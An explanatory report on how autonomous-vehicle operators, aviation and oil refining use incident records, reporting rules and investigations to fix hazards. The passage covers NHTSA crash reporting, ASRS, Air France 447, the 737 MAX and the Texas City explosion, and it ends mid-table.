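# Learning from incident records: how autonomous driving and other high-risk fields turn failures into safer systems

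## What it means to learn from incident records

Learning from incidents means using evidence from a failure to change the system that failed. Aviation, the railways and the chemical industry have done this for decades. Companies that put driverless cars on public roads now do it too, partly because regulators require it. These cars use an automated driving system (ADS), which is hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits. Those limits, called the operating domain, are the roads, places, speeds and weather in which the system may drive.

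An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused harm, broke a rule or came close to doing either. An incident record is the stored evidence of that event, such as sensor logs, video, reports and citations. Engineers can usually find a change that would have prevented the recorded event, but it is harder to tell whether that change removes the underlying danger.

### A chain across a driveway

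In an invented case, an empty driverless taxi needs to turn round on a narrow street. It drives into a private driveway at walking pace and clips a thin chain hung between two posts. One post leans over. The taxi stops, reverses and drives off.

The first step is detection. The car's software misses the event because the jolt was too small to trip the collision threshold, but the owner of the driveway finds the leaning post, checks her doorbell camera and phones the company. Someone there then does the triage, deciding how serious the event is, who has to hear about it and how much engineering time it deserves. The damage is minor, but the event looks more serious once the person on duty considers that people also hang chains in front of loading docks and open trenches.

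Engineers then reconstruct the incident by lining up the taxi's log with the doorbell video and working out what data the software had at each moment. The lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, returned a few points from the chain, but a filter discarded them as noise, and the route planner treated the driveway as free space.

Investigators then use causal analysis to work out which of these facts mattered. A common tool is counterfactual simulation, which replays a recorded event with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. The simulated taxi stops short of the chain if the filter is loosened, and it never turns into the driveway if the map marks the driveway as private.

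Both results suggest a repair, but other repairs are possible, and the options vary widely in how many situations they cover. Blocking this one driveway on the map takes minutes but only prevents collisions with one chain. Banning turns in all private driveways covers every chained driveway in the city but no chained car park. Loosening the filter might let the software detect chains, ropes and cables anywhere, but the car would also sometimes brake for spray or drifting leaves, which risks a collision from behind. The map edit is an overfitted repair, meaning a change that prevents the recorded incident but not other instances of the same hazard, or that creates new failures. The looser filter could also be one if the needless braking is bad enough.

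Before release, engineers replay the original log against the new software, then test variations such as a lower chain, a rope, dusk or rain. They also run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken behaviour that used to work. The company sends the update to a few cars first, then to the rest of the fleet. If the flaw amounts to a safety defect, the company must file a recall, a formal correction of the defect, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For an ADS, a recall is usually a software update. The company then monitors the fleet for further contact with thin barriers and for new problems such as unexplained braking. When only one event is known, a few months without another are very weak evidence that the fix worked.

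*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Arnold and Perren, 2022), a report by the consultancy TRL for the British transport ministry, summarizes the practice of Britain's air, marine and rail investigators in four stages: report, respond, react and refine. Refining works differently for automated cars because a software update can change how every car in a fleet behaves, whereas a conventional car rarely changes the way it operates after approval. Arnold and Perren accept that an update meant to improve safety might reduce it. The process therefore has to be a loop, in which monitoring the last repair also serves to detect the next incident.

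### Incident, hazard and cause

The leaning post was evidence of an incident. A hazard is a condition of the system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and an incident is a single instance of it. The hazard here could be described as a car that does not reliably detect thin barriers at bumper height and drives in places where people hang them. If the engineers define the hazard as this particular chain, the repair will protect almost nobody, but a definition as broad as "perception errors" would leave them unable to test whether the hazard is gone.

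If the taxi had stopped just short of the chain, the event would have been a near miss, an incident that could have caused harm but did not. The hazard would have been the same, but there might well be no record of it. Near misses matter because they are far more common than crashes. Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022), in a companion volume of *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, class collisions as lagging measures, which show harm already done, and near misses and traffic violations as leading measures, which serve as proxies for possible future harm. Leading measures give much larger datasets, but they acknowledge that no one has yet established how closely these measures track real risk in automated cars, and that no one can until the cars are on the road. Aviation has collected voluntary, confidential reports of near misses for decades.

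A cause is a condition or event without which the incident would not have happened, or would have been less likely. By this definition, the incident with the chain had at least five causes, and nothing in the log justifies singling out one of them as the cause. The filter discarded thin objects. The map did not distinguish private driveways from side streets. The planner could choose a driveway for a turn without human advice. The test scenarios contained no chains, and the owner had not hung anything bright on hers.

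James Reason, a British psychologist, gave the standard account of this in the 1990s. A hazardous system has several layers of defence, each with holes, like slices of Swiss cheese. Harm gets through only when holes in all the layers line up. Some holes are active failures, which are errors close to the event in time and place. Others are latent conditions, such as a design decision or a gap in testing, which can go unnoticed for years. Closing any one hole would have protected the post, but the others would remain and could line up in some other way. The model doesn't include a method for finding the layers, though, and it works best when they fail independently, which software layers often don't. If a company's data lacks chains, they may be missing both from the training of the perception software and from the simulator that tests it.

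### Where the records come from

For self-driving cars, six kinds of record supply most of the evidence, and each has its own blind spot.

- On-board logs are the richest. They hold the sensor readings, the software's classification of each object and the commands that followed. An event that the software did not register sits in them unmarked until something else prompts an engineer to look. Conventional cars carry a much poorer device, the event data recorder, which saves a few seconds around a crash; in December 2024 NHTSA published a rule extending the pre-crash part beyond five seconds, and it has since proposed changes to that rule in response to petitions.
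- Mandatory crash reports reach the regulator in a standard form, and most of their content becomes public. They begin at physical contact.
- Traffic citations come from police officers or enforcement cameras, with no stake in the company's reputation. They exist only where someone was watching and where local law provides for ticketing a car with no driver, and they give the rule that the car broke without the reason.
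- Third-party cameras, on doorbells, buses and bystanders' phones, can contradict a company's account. They offer one angle, by luck, and no view of the software.
- Remote-assistance logs record the advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle that asks for help. They are good evidence of what confuses the software. A car whose software is confidently wrong sends no request, so the chain would not appear here at all.
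- Public complaints catch the leaning post, the blocked garage and the frightened cyclist. They are often vague about time and place, and they depend on people knowing whom to call.

Perren and colleagues argue that in-vehicle data will be the main source for any monitoring scheme, but police and public reports cover events that a vehicle may miss or be unable to detect. The company also holds the logs and remote-assistance records, and it has the most to lose from them. Citations, cameras and complaints are the main outside check.

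Better recording can also make a company look worse. On its crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one without it, simply because it learns of more of them. The problem is worst for driver assistance in privately owned cars, whose makers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them.

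### The Standing General Order

The main US source of mandatory reports is an order NHTSA first issued in June 2021. It binds only the manufacturers and operators it names, 106 of them by the spring of 2026. It covers ADS and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies to crashes on publicly accessible roads if an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver-assistance system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company must report within five calendar days if anyone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an air bag deployed. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. Other ADS crashes must be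 reported by the 15th of the following month if property damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the damage is lower but the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or was the striking vehicle. Level 2 systems have no monthly reporting category.

The reporting period starts when the company receives notice, which under the order can be a press report, a customer's claim or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. Late, incomplete or untruthful reporting can cost the company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

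Under these rules, whether the chain incident must be reported depends on where the chain hung and whether the taxi hit it. If the taxi hit it at the edge of the street, a monthly report is due even if the repair costs $50, because the taxi was the only vehicle involved and it damaged a post. If the chain hung a few metres up the drive, the crash arguably did not happen on a publicly accessible road, so the order would not apply. If the taxi stopped just short of the chain, there was no crash to report in either place.

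The 2025 amendment mostly eased the reporting requirements. It ended a one-day deadline that had applied to some crashes, introduced the $1,000 threshold, and stopped requiring monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. It also let one company report on behalf of several unless they hold different information. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, the consumer research and advocacy group Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version exempted some reporting and did little about companies that under-report.

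The threshold is the change most likely to reduce learning. It excludes low-cost crashes in which another vehicle hit the ADS vehicle, and many of those are bumps to a parked or waiting car. But it also excludes light rear-end collisions after unnecessary stops, and an engineer who had loosened a noise filter would want to know about a cluster of those. NHTSA says that, in its experience with thousands of reports, minor "fender benders" are less useful, and that it still receives reports of serious crashes. This is a reasonable way for a regulator to ration its attention, but it makes the side effects of a repair harder to notice early.

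In its May notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA responded to fourteen public comments, kept its crash-reporting order in its current form, and asked the White House budget office to approve the reporting for three more years. Under US paperwork law, companies don't have to report without that office's approval. NHTSA forecast about 5,425 ADS crash reports a year. It also plans to turn the order, which otherwise expires in April 2028, into a permanent regulation.

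In the same notice, NHTSA explains that it excludes near misses because requiring reports of events with no physical impact would add to the burden on industry. It could have put more weight on a second argument, the difficulty of defining a near miss. Its definition of a crash is deliberately objective, to spare companies subjective judgements, and any near-miss rule would have to specify how close counts as near. Still, the exclusion leaves out whole classes of problems. In July 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reported the agency's finding that driverless vehicles were driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and its demand that developers present solutions by the end of the month. The order doesn't require companies to report a car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, so NHTSA can act on such events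 only if it learns of them some other way.

The redactions are an equally serious gap for outsiders. Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the narrative of what happened. The public files also give only the month of each crash. Companies don't have to report mileage or fleet size under the order, so outsiders can't tell whether a company with forty crashes is safer than one with ten. NHTSA defends this too, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparison. The agency can request mileage when it investigates.

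Anyone outside NHTSA who wants to know whether a particular software update worked therefore has to use a file in which the version may be blacked out, the date is approximate and the distance driven is missing. The update isn't in the file either, because NHTSA tracks corrections separately, under its recall procedures.

### Who acts on the records

NHTSA can demand information, investigate suspected defects and order recalls. It can also open a recall query to examine whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It does not approve vehicles or their software before they go on the road, and it does not enforce traffic law, which is the job of states and cities.

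The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected crashes and publishes a probable cause with safety recommendations. It can subpoena evidence but cannot order a recall or write a rule, so its recommendations take effect only if a regulator, a state or a company adopts them.

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers both kinds of work in one statute. An in-use regulator, similar to NHTSA, will check that authorised vehicles stay safe and legal throughout their lives. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, describes a broader scope than the American system has. The regulator would look into collisions and also traffic infractions, including ones as minor as stopping on a pedestrian crossing. Operators of cars with nobody in charge on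 board would have to notify it of incidents. It could also use information from police and highway authorities, cameras, vehicle owners and public complaints. Its sanctions run from compliance notices and fines to withdrawal of a vehicle's authorisation.

The counterpart to the NTSB is a corps of statutory inspectors. *Beyond the green light*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes them as modelled on the country's air, rail and marine accident branches. Their purpose under the Act is to understand and reduce risk, and "no part of that purpose" is to establish blame or liability. They can require people to hand over information and to leave evidence undisturbed. They may investigate any incident that causes damage or "has the potential to cause damage", which includes near misses. They may also investigate events off the road that would have counted if they had happened on it, which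 solves the problem with the driveway.

None of this is fully in operation yet. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Ministers are still settling the safety principles that will guide authorisation, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* consultation of June 2026 leaves open whether those principles will also be used to monitor cars already on the road. Manufacturers may still do the analysis under the wider system. Arnold and Perren expected that even in an investigation led by the regulator, the manufacturer would probably find the causes, with the operator's help.

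## Aviation: confidential reports, independent investigation and mandatory fixes

Aircraft manufacturers also do much of the technical analysis when something fails, but many others hold evidence. In the United States, crews and mechanics send confidential reports to NASA, airlines download data from ordinary flights, and the NTSB investigates accidents. A finding can come from any of these sources, but only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, can compel anyone to act on it. The FAA can require a repair on every aircraft of a given design.

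### Confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, outside Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same spot and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots about it, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

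The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had little reason to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA brought in NASA to run it from April 1976. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), accepts voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that needs prompt attention, they send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it. They merge several reports of one event into a single record and sometimes phone the reporter to clear up details. They then return the strip of the form with the reporter's name, remove anything else that could identify the person, code the report for the public database and destroy the original.

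Reporters need the returned strip as proof that they filed, because filing brings limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the pilot reported within ten days of the violation or of learning about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. Pilots with another violation in the previous five years don't qualify. The protection therefore covers honest mistakes that ended without an accident, which a regulator would otherwise be least likely to hear about.

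By April 2026, ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 280 reports. Many alerts concern small, fixable problems. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that crews would not mistake a closed area for a usable one. After another alert, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern and arranged to correct them.

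ASRS cannot order such changes. NASA does not verify the reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns, and nobody else can check them once the originals are gone. A rise in reports of an error might mean that it has become more common, or only that more people are reporting it. Although the system is good for discovering hazards, it therefore cannot reliably measure whether a repair reduced one.

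### Flight data from every airline

Flight-data monitoring fills part of that gap. An airline downloads the recorded speeds, altitudes and control inputs from its routine flights, and software flags events outside set limits, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. Nobody has to file a report, and the airline knows how many flights it made, so it can calculate the rate of these events before and after a change. The data don't show why a crew did something, so the airline has to ask them, usually under an agreement with the pilots' union that restricts the use of the data for discipline.

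Airlines also pool their data. The FAA launched the main American scheme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, in 2007. An airline that sees three terrain warnings at one airport may reasonably blame its crews, but if twenty airlines each see three, the approach procedure is a more likely cause. NASA described ASRS, on its fortieth anniversary, as one of 185 information sources that the FAA and the industry used to monitor risk.

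Data on a hazard can accumulate without anyone acting on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then reviewed records already collected between October 2021 and December 2024 and counted 15,214 occasions when a helicopter and an airliner near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these they were much closer. The NTSB concluded that the design of the airspace "posed an intolerable risk to aviation safety", and the Secretary of Transportation acted at once on its urgent recommendations.

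### From a recommendation to an order

Under international rules, the countries where an aircraft was registered, designed and built can take part in an accident investigation. The investigators look for causes and leave liability to the courts. Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) calls for the industry to "restore and reinforce the global learning cycle", partly through more timely and transparent investigation reports.

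Even a prompt report may change little. Before the Washington collision, the NTSB had urged the FAA, without success, to require cockpit equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. Afterwards, the NTSB simulated the accident with that equipment on board and found that the airliner's crew would have received a first alert 59 seconds before impact. It has since objected that a bill in Congress, the ALERT Act, would not fully carry out the NTSB's recommendations.

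A regulator makes a fix mandatory by issuing an airworthiness directive. It does this when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists, or will develop, in other aircraft or parts of the same design. The directive identifies the affected models or parts, the required action and the deadline, and an operator that misses the deadline is not allowed to fly the aircraft. Operators can use a different method if the regulator approves it. Other countries usually adopt the directives of the country responsible for the design, so a single finding can lead to changes across a worldwide fleet within days.

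### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its airspeed readings came from three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. According to the French investigation authority BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes while the captain was out of the cockpit. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. The two co-pilots made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft and did not recognise that it was approaching a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft stayed stalled until it hit the water, less than four and a half minutes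 after the first bad reading.

Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012) quotes the BEA's finding that the icing phenomenon "was known but misunderstood by the aviation community". The European regulator, EASA, had analysed earlier cases and decided not to require a change of probe, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Air France had chosen to replace its Thales "AA" probes with the newer "BA" model from the same company, and the work began two days before the crash.

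The airline finished that replacement by 11 June. EASA went further and reviewed airlines' in-service reports, which prompted operators to report more icing events, including some from before the accident. Its directive then banned the AA probe from A330s and A340s and allowed only one BA probe among the three on each aircraft. In August Air France fitted probes from another manufacturer, Goodrich, in two positions, and early in 2010 it chose to replace the third as well. If EASA had required only the swap that Air France had already made, every A330 could have been left with three BA probes, whose behaviour in ice crystals nobody understood well.

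All of this happened before search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed in 2011. Automatic maintenance messages from the aircraft had already pointed to a problem with its speed measurements. EASA called its directive a precaution, and could conclude that other aircraft had unreliable probes without knowing exactly why this one had crashed.

The other half of the repair, though, depended on the recorders, which showed that the loss of speed information was temporary and that the crew never diagnosed the stall. Better probes would make such emergencies rarer but would not prepare pilots to handle them. Air France had added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed in the summer of 2009, including flight at high altitude with reduced protections and the approach to a stall. The BEA later recommended that training include the effects of surprise, because pilots had been practising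 a scenario they knew was coming. It also asked EASA to review a stall warning that stopped working when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Deep in a stall, the warning could stop and then sound again as the pilot correctly began to lower the nose.

EASA applied the lessons to other aircraft designs through certification standards. It tightened its specification for new probes in October 2009 and in 2011 proposed requiring probes on new large aircraft to work normally in ice crystals. The BEA's list of changes is good evidence that equipment, training and standards changed in response. However, it does not give the rate of probe blockages after the probes were replaced, which would show more directly whether the hazard shrank.

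The criminal case took far longer. In April 2023 a court acquitted Airbus and Air France. It found some imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and imposed the maximum fine of €225,000, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal, Newsday (2026) reported. If the probe replacement had depended on that standard of proof, the A330 fleet might have waited 17 years.

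### The Boeing 737 MAX

A directive helps only if the repair it orders fixes the problem. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Boeing had added a flight-control function called MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, whenever a sensor showed the main wing at too steep an angle to the air. It relied on one sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight that sensor was wrong, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to counter it.

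The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way the day before. The crew on that flight, with a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric stabiliser trim and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance log entry left out the stall warning and the runaway stabiliser, so engineers and the next crew had incomplete information. As with TWA 514, a near miss had revealed the hazard, but the people who needed to know about it did not find out.

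The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. It gave operators three days to add to the flight manual a description of the fault and instructions for pilots to switch off the electric trim and then trim by hand. The directive did not mention MCAS, and the software remained unchanged while Boeing worked on a redesign.

In early December, FAA analysts estimated that leaving the design uncorrected would lead to about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives made this figure public a year later. The estimate already included a generous allowance for the new instructions, because the analysts had assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and respond correctly within ten seconds. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying until the new software was ready, in effect accepting the risk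 of a second crash in the next few months.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Again one sensor failed and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the directive required. But the aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still near take-off power, and the air loads on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew's handling of speed and thrust. The objection is fair for this crash, but a fix that works only if a startled crew also manages its speed well is weak.

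Only 387 MAXs were in service by then, whereas the lifetime estimate assumed a fleet of thousands. If the estimate had been about right, another crash within four months of the directive would have been very unlikely. More plausibly, far more than one crew in a hundred would struggle. The NTSB found a reason in September 2019. When Boeing tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator, it had not included the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off at the same time.

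The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to return in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors, activates only once per event and leaves the pilot enough control to override it. The second directive removed the dependence on a single sensor, which the first had asked pilots to compensate for, and also required new pilot training.

### Do airlines learn from incidents?

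Two crashes can't settle whether airlines generally learn from failure. Researchers have tried to measure it across the industry. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, used NTSB records of 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and asked whether airlines improved more after events with varied causes or after events with similar ones. Their measure of variety was

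$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{23} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of causes in category $i$. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and one with four different causes scores 1.39.

They then compared each airline's annual rate of accidents and incidents with its experience in the previous three years, controlling for size, age, profitability, the number and severity of earlier events, and the industry's overall experience. Airlines with more earlier events tended to have lower rates afterwards, and greater variety in the causes of those events was associated with a further reduction. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against an average of 4.07.

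Haunschild and Sullivan think that varied failures lead an airline to look for causes beyond pilot error. An executive they interviewed gave the example of an airline where a pilot took off without de-icing and, within a year, mechanics forgot to replace covers on an engine drive. The two accidents had nothing obvious in common until the airline noticed the hazard behind both, which was that the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to keep departures on time.

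Airlines differed widely around this average, however. The largest carriers had only 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, so they could not have cut their rate by 1.66, and the benefit of variety did not appear among them. Their rates did fall as the industry gained experience, which Haunschild and Sullivan measured by the total miles flown by all airlines. But that total rises every year while technology improves and regulation tightens, so this is weak evidence that large airlines learn specifically from other airlines' crashes.

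Their result on repeated causes is less flattering to aviation. Having had more errors of one type reduced an airline's later errors of that type only in accidents with a single cause, not in those where several causes combined.

Near misses seem to be even harder to learn from. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) followed airlines (64, according to Newswise) from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger.

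Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* gives an example of the harm this can cause. In March 2000 a Southwest jet came in steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, ran through a blast fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a petrol station. Pilots had landed safely after such approaches there before, and each safe landing had made the next approach look normal. The same release describes a month of surveillance at Atlanta's airport, in which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible taxiway collision 21 times in 253,360 encounters. Madsen and colleagues ask whether such a count indicates danger or skill at handling close traffic. Nobody can tell from the count alone, and people inclined to think well of their own operation will probably conclude that it shows skill.

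Some events never reach the safety department. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports, 1,744 of them usable, that pilots at one European airline filed between 2002 and 2019. Three quarters described slips in carrying out a task, such as doing a procedure in the wrong order. Fewer than 9% described poor judgement or decisions. Reports alone can't show how often pilots make bad decisions, but pilots in an earlier survey said they were unlikely to report them.

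In the same study, confidential reports mentioned an average of 1.76 underlying conditions, compared with 1.22 in ordinary reports. Part of that gap may reflect what pilots choose to report in confidence, since routine rule-breaking appeared more often in confidential reports and reports of violations gave more background anyway. Most of the conditions were personal, such as fatigue or inattention. The researchers dropped the categories for management and organisational failures after a trial showed that these did not suit the reports. Pilots can report that they were tired but may not know why their roster was so tiring.

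### Bauranov's proposal for robotaxis

Aleksandar Bauranov argues in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, summer 2026) that driverless cars need a version of this system. He points to failures that recur across companies, such as cars that keep moving after hitting someone, and proposes a goal of "zero repeats". Under his proposal, NHTSA would maintain a common taxonomy of incidents and hazardous behaviours, and would widen the Standing General Order to cover events such as emergency braking, sensor faults and takeovers by remote staff. Congress would let the agency issue directives to every operator when one company's car revealed a dangerous failure. Each operator would then have to test for the problem, correct it and demonstrate the result by a deadline. Some serious incidents would get an independent public analysis, and a voluntary reporting system would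 protect people who come forward.

The directive is the most important part and also differs most from the aviation practice it is modeled on. Airworthiness directives are usually specific, although Bauranov writes that the FAA defines the unsafe condition and leaves the method to the airlines. EASA's order on the A330 listed the part numbers of the probes and limited how many could go on each aircraft. EASA could do that because the aircraft shared parts. Two robotaxi companies may have different sensors and software, so their cars can make the same mistake for unrelated reasons.

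Bauranov proposes regulating what the vehicle does rather than its code, so companies would not have to reveal proprietary software. But a suitable test would be hard to design. A directive requiring every company to pass one reconstructed crash could lead the whole industry to adopt fixes that work only for that crash. A directive against "unsafe movement after a collision" would be broad enough, but someone would have to decide which movements are unsafe. A car struck on a railway crossing, for example, should probably move off it. NHTSA would need varied test scenarios, some of them withheld from the companies, and staff able to judge the results.

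Confidential reporting also changes when there is no pilot. Pilots sent about 69% of the reports that ASRS received in February 2026. Robotaxi companies have remote assistants, technicians and test engineers who notice problems, but protection from an FAA penalty would not help them. They have more to fear from their employer, so they would need protection against dismissal and breach-of-confidentiality claims. On the other hand, the driving software's logs avoid one weakness of pilvot reports, which appear to leave out embarrassing decisions. The logs are closer to flight-data monitoring than to ASRS.

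Bauranov counts the small number of operators as an advantage, because a handful of companies can coordinate more easily than hundreds of airlines. But it also makes anonymity nearly impossible. By his figure, Waymo provides more than 95% of US robotaxi rides, so removing its name from a pooled report would not hide its identity. Waymo would also learn less from pooling than its smaller rivals would, so it would have little commercial reason to volunteer. Requiring it to take part might still be worthwhile, because new entrants could test against hazards that Waymo's cars had already met.

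A wider reporting rule would help most with hazards that nobody yet recognises. It would also produce many reports of hard braking, most of them harmless, and work by Madsen and colleagues suggests that organisations overlook near misses that don't look dangerous. ASRS copes because experienced analysts read the reports it receives. NHTSA, which Bauranov says lost a quarter of its staff in 2025, would need similar analysts before the extra data did much good.

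Software updates are the other advantage he claims, since companies can send them out far faster than airlines can deal with hundreds of grounded 737 MAXs. But the MAX repair was also largely a software change, and although it was quick to install, Boeing and the FAA took twenty months to design it and satisfy themselves that it was safe. Frequent releases also make it harder to verify that a fix is still in place. An airline that has fitted the right probe can show an inspector the part number years later, but a robotaxi that passes a test in March may be running different software by May. A cross-operator directive would therefore have to require each company to repeat a regression test, indefinitely, for every release that could affect the behaviour.

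## Oil refining: the Texas City explosion of 2005

Before 2005, many oil refineries judged their safety mainly by how often workers got hurt, although most of those injuries had nothing to do with explosions. An airline that monitors steep approaches, by contrast, is tracking events that can end in a crash. Process safety is the discipline of preventing fires, explosions and accidental chemical releases at plants that handle hazardous materials. It depends on sound pipework, working instruments and operators who understand what is happening inside the equipment. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and cuts, and depends more on handrails, gloves and harnesses. A site can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety, as BP's refinery at Texas City, near Houston, was.

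### How the tower overflowed

On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructs what happened almost minute by minute.

The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Operators often filled the tower past the top of that span, against the written procedure, because a low level could damage the furnace. The night shift did the same. One alarm sounded, as they expected, but nobody noticed that a second, independent alarm set slightly higher had failed to sound. By the time they stopped filling the tower, it held 13 feet of liquid.

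The day shift resumed pumping at 9:51 a.m. After a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the operator at the control board kept the outlet valve closed. For about three hours, liquid went in and almost none came out.

The gauge sensed the buoyancy of a cylinder hanging in the liquid. Once liquid covered the cylinder completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, which fell as the furnace heated it. The display therefore showed the level falling from 97% to 78% of the gauge's range while the real level climbed to 158 feet. The operator expected some drop during heating, so the reading looked normal. He could not easily check it, because the sight glass, a window onto the liquid, had been unreadable for years because of grime, and the control system showed flow in and flow out on separate screens. He had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

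Just before 1 p.m. the tower finally began to drain, and soon more liquid was leaving than entering. But the hot outgoing liquid warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, and the tower's contents expanded until they spilled over the top into the overhead pipe at 1:14. The weight of the liquid in the pipe forced open three relief valves. These sent about 51,900 gallons towards a blowdown drum, a vessel of 1950s design with a tall stack open to the air. The drum and stack could hold about 22,800 gallons. Some of the excess ran into the sewer, and some shot out of the stack, evaporated as it fell and formed a flammable cloud. An idling diesel pickup probably ignited it at 1:20.

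The explosion killed 15 contractors in or near temporary trailers and injured 180 other people. The closest trailer was 121 feet from the drum. BP had put the trailers there for convenience during work on a different unit, and nobody in them was involved in the start-up.

Staff had already reported the faulty gauge and dirty sight glass, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the gauge. The day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the alarms because the unit was starting up, then initialled the checks as complete.

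EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reported that BP's own investigation stressed its staff's failure to follow procedures. The investigation also counted the position of the trailers and the design of the stack among its critical factors, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put much more weight on budget cuts, training and management. The refinery's own data support that view, because an unusually careless crew would not explain how often the liquid level went above the gauge's range. It did so in 15 of the 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, the last of which ended in the explosion, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour.

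### Eight earlier releases

The same drum and stack had caused eight serious incidents since 1994. Amoco ran the refinery until it merged with BP in 1999.

| Date | What happened | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 1994 | Another tower overfilled. Its relief valves opened and a vapour cloud formed. | Amoco wrote one safety report on this release and the next, with nine actions. It left four unfinished and did not change the drum. |
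| 17 February 1994 | Leaking relief valves on that tower released vapour through the stack. | See above. Operators shut down part of the unit to stop the release. |
| 27 February 1994 | Relief valves on a third tower opened five or six times in four hours, producing a large cloud. | Staff logged an environmental event: one discharge of two or three minutes. |
| 8 May 1995 | An operator left a vent valve open for more than 20 hours during a start-up of the tower that overflowed in 2005. | An environmental investigation blamed operator error. Someone marked "open" and "closed" where the valve's chain hung down. |
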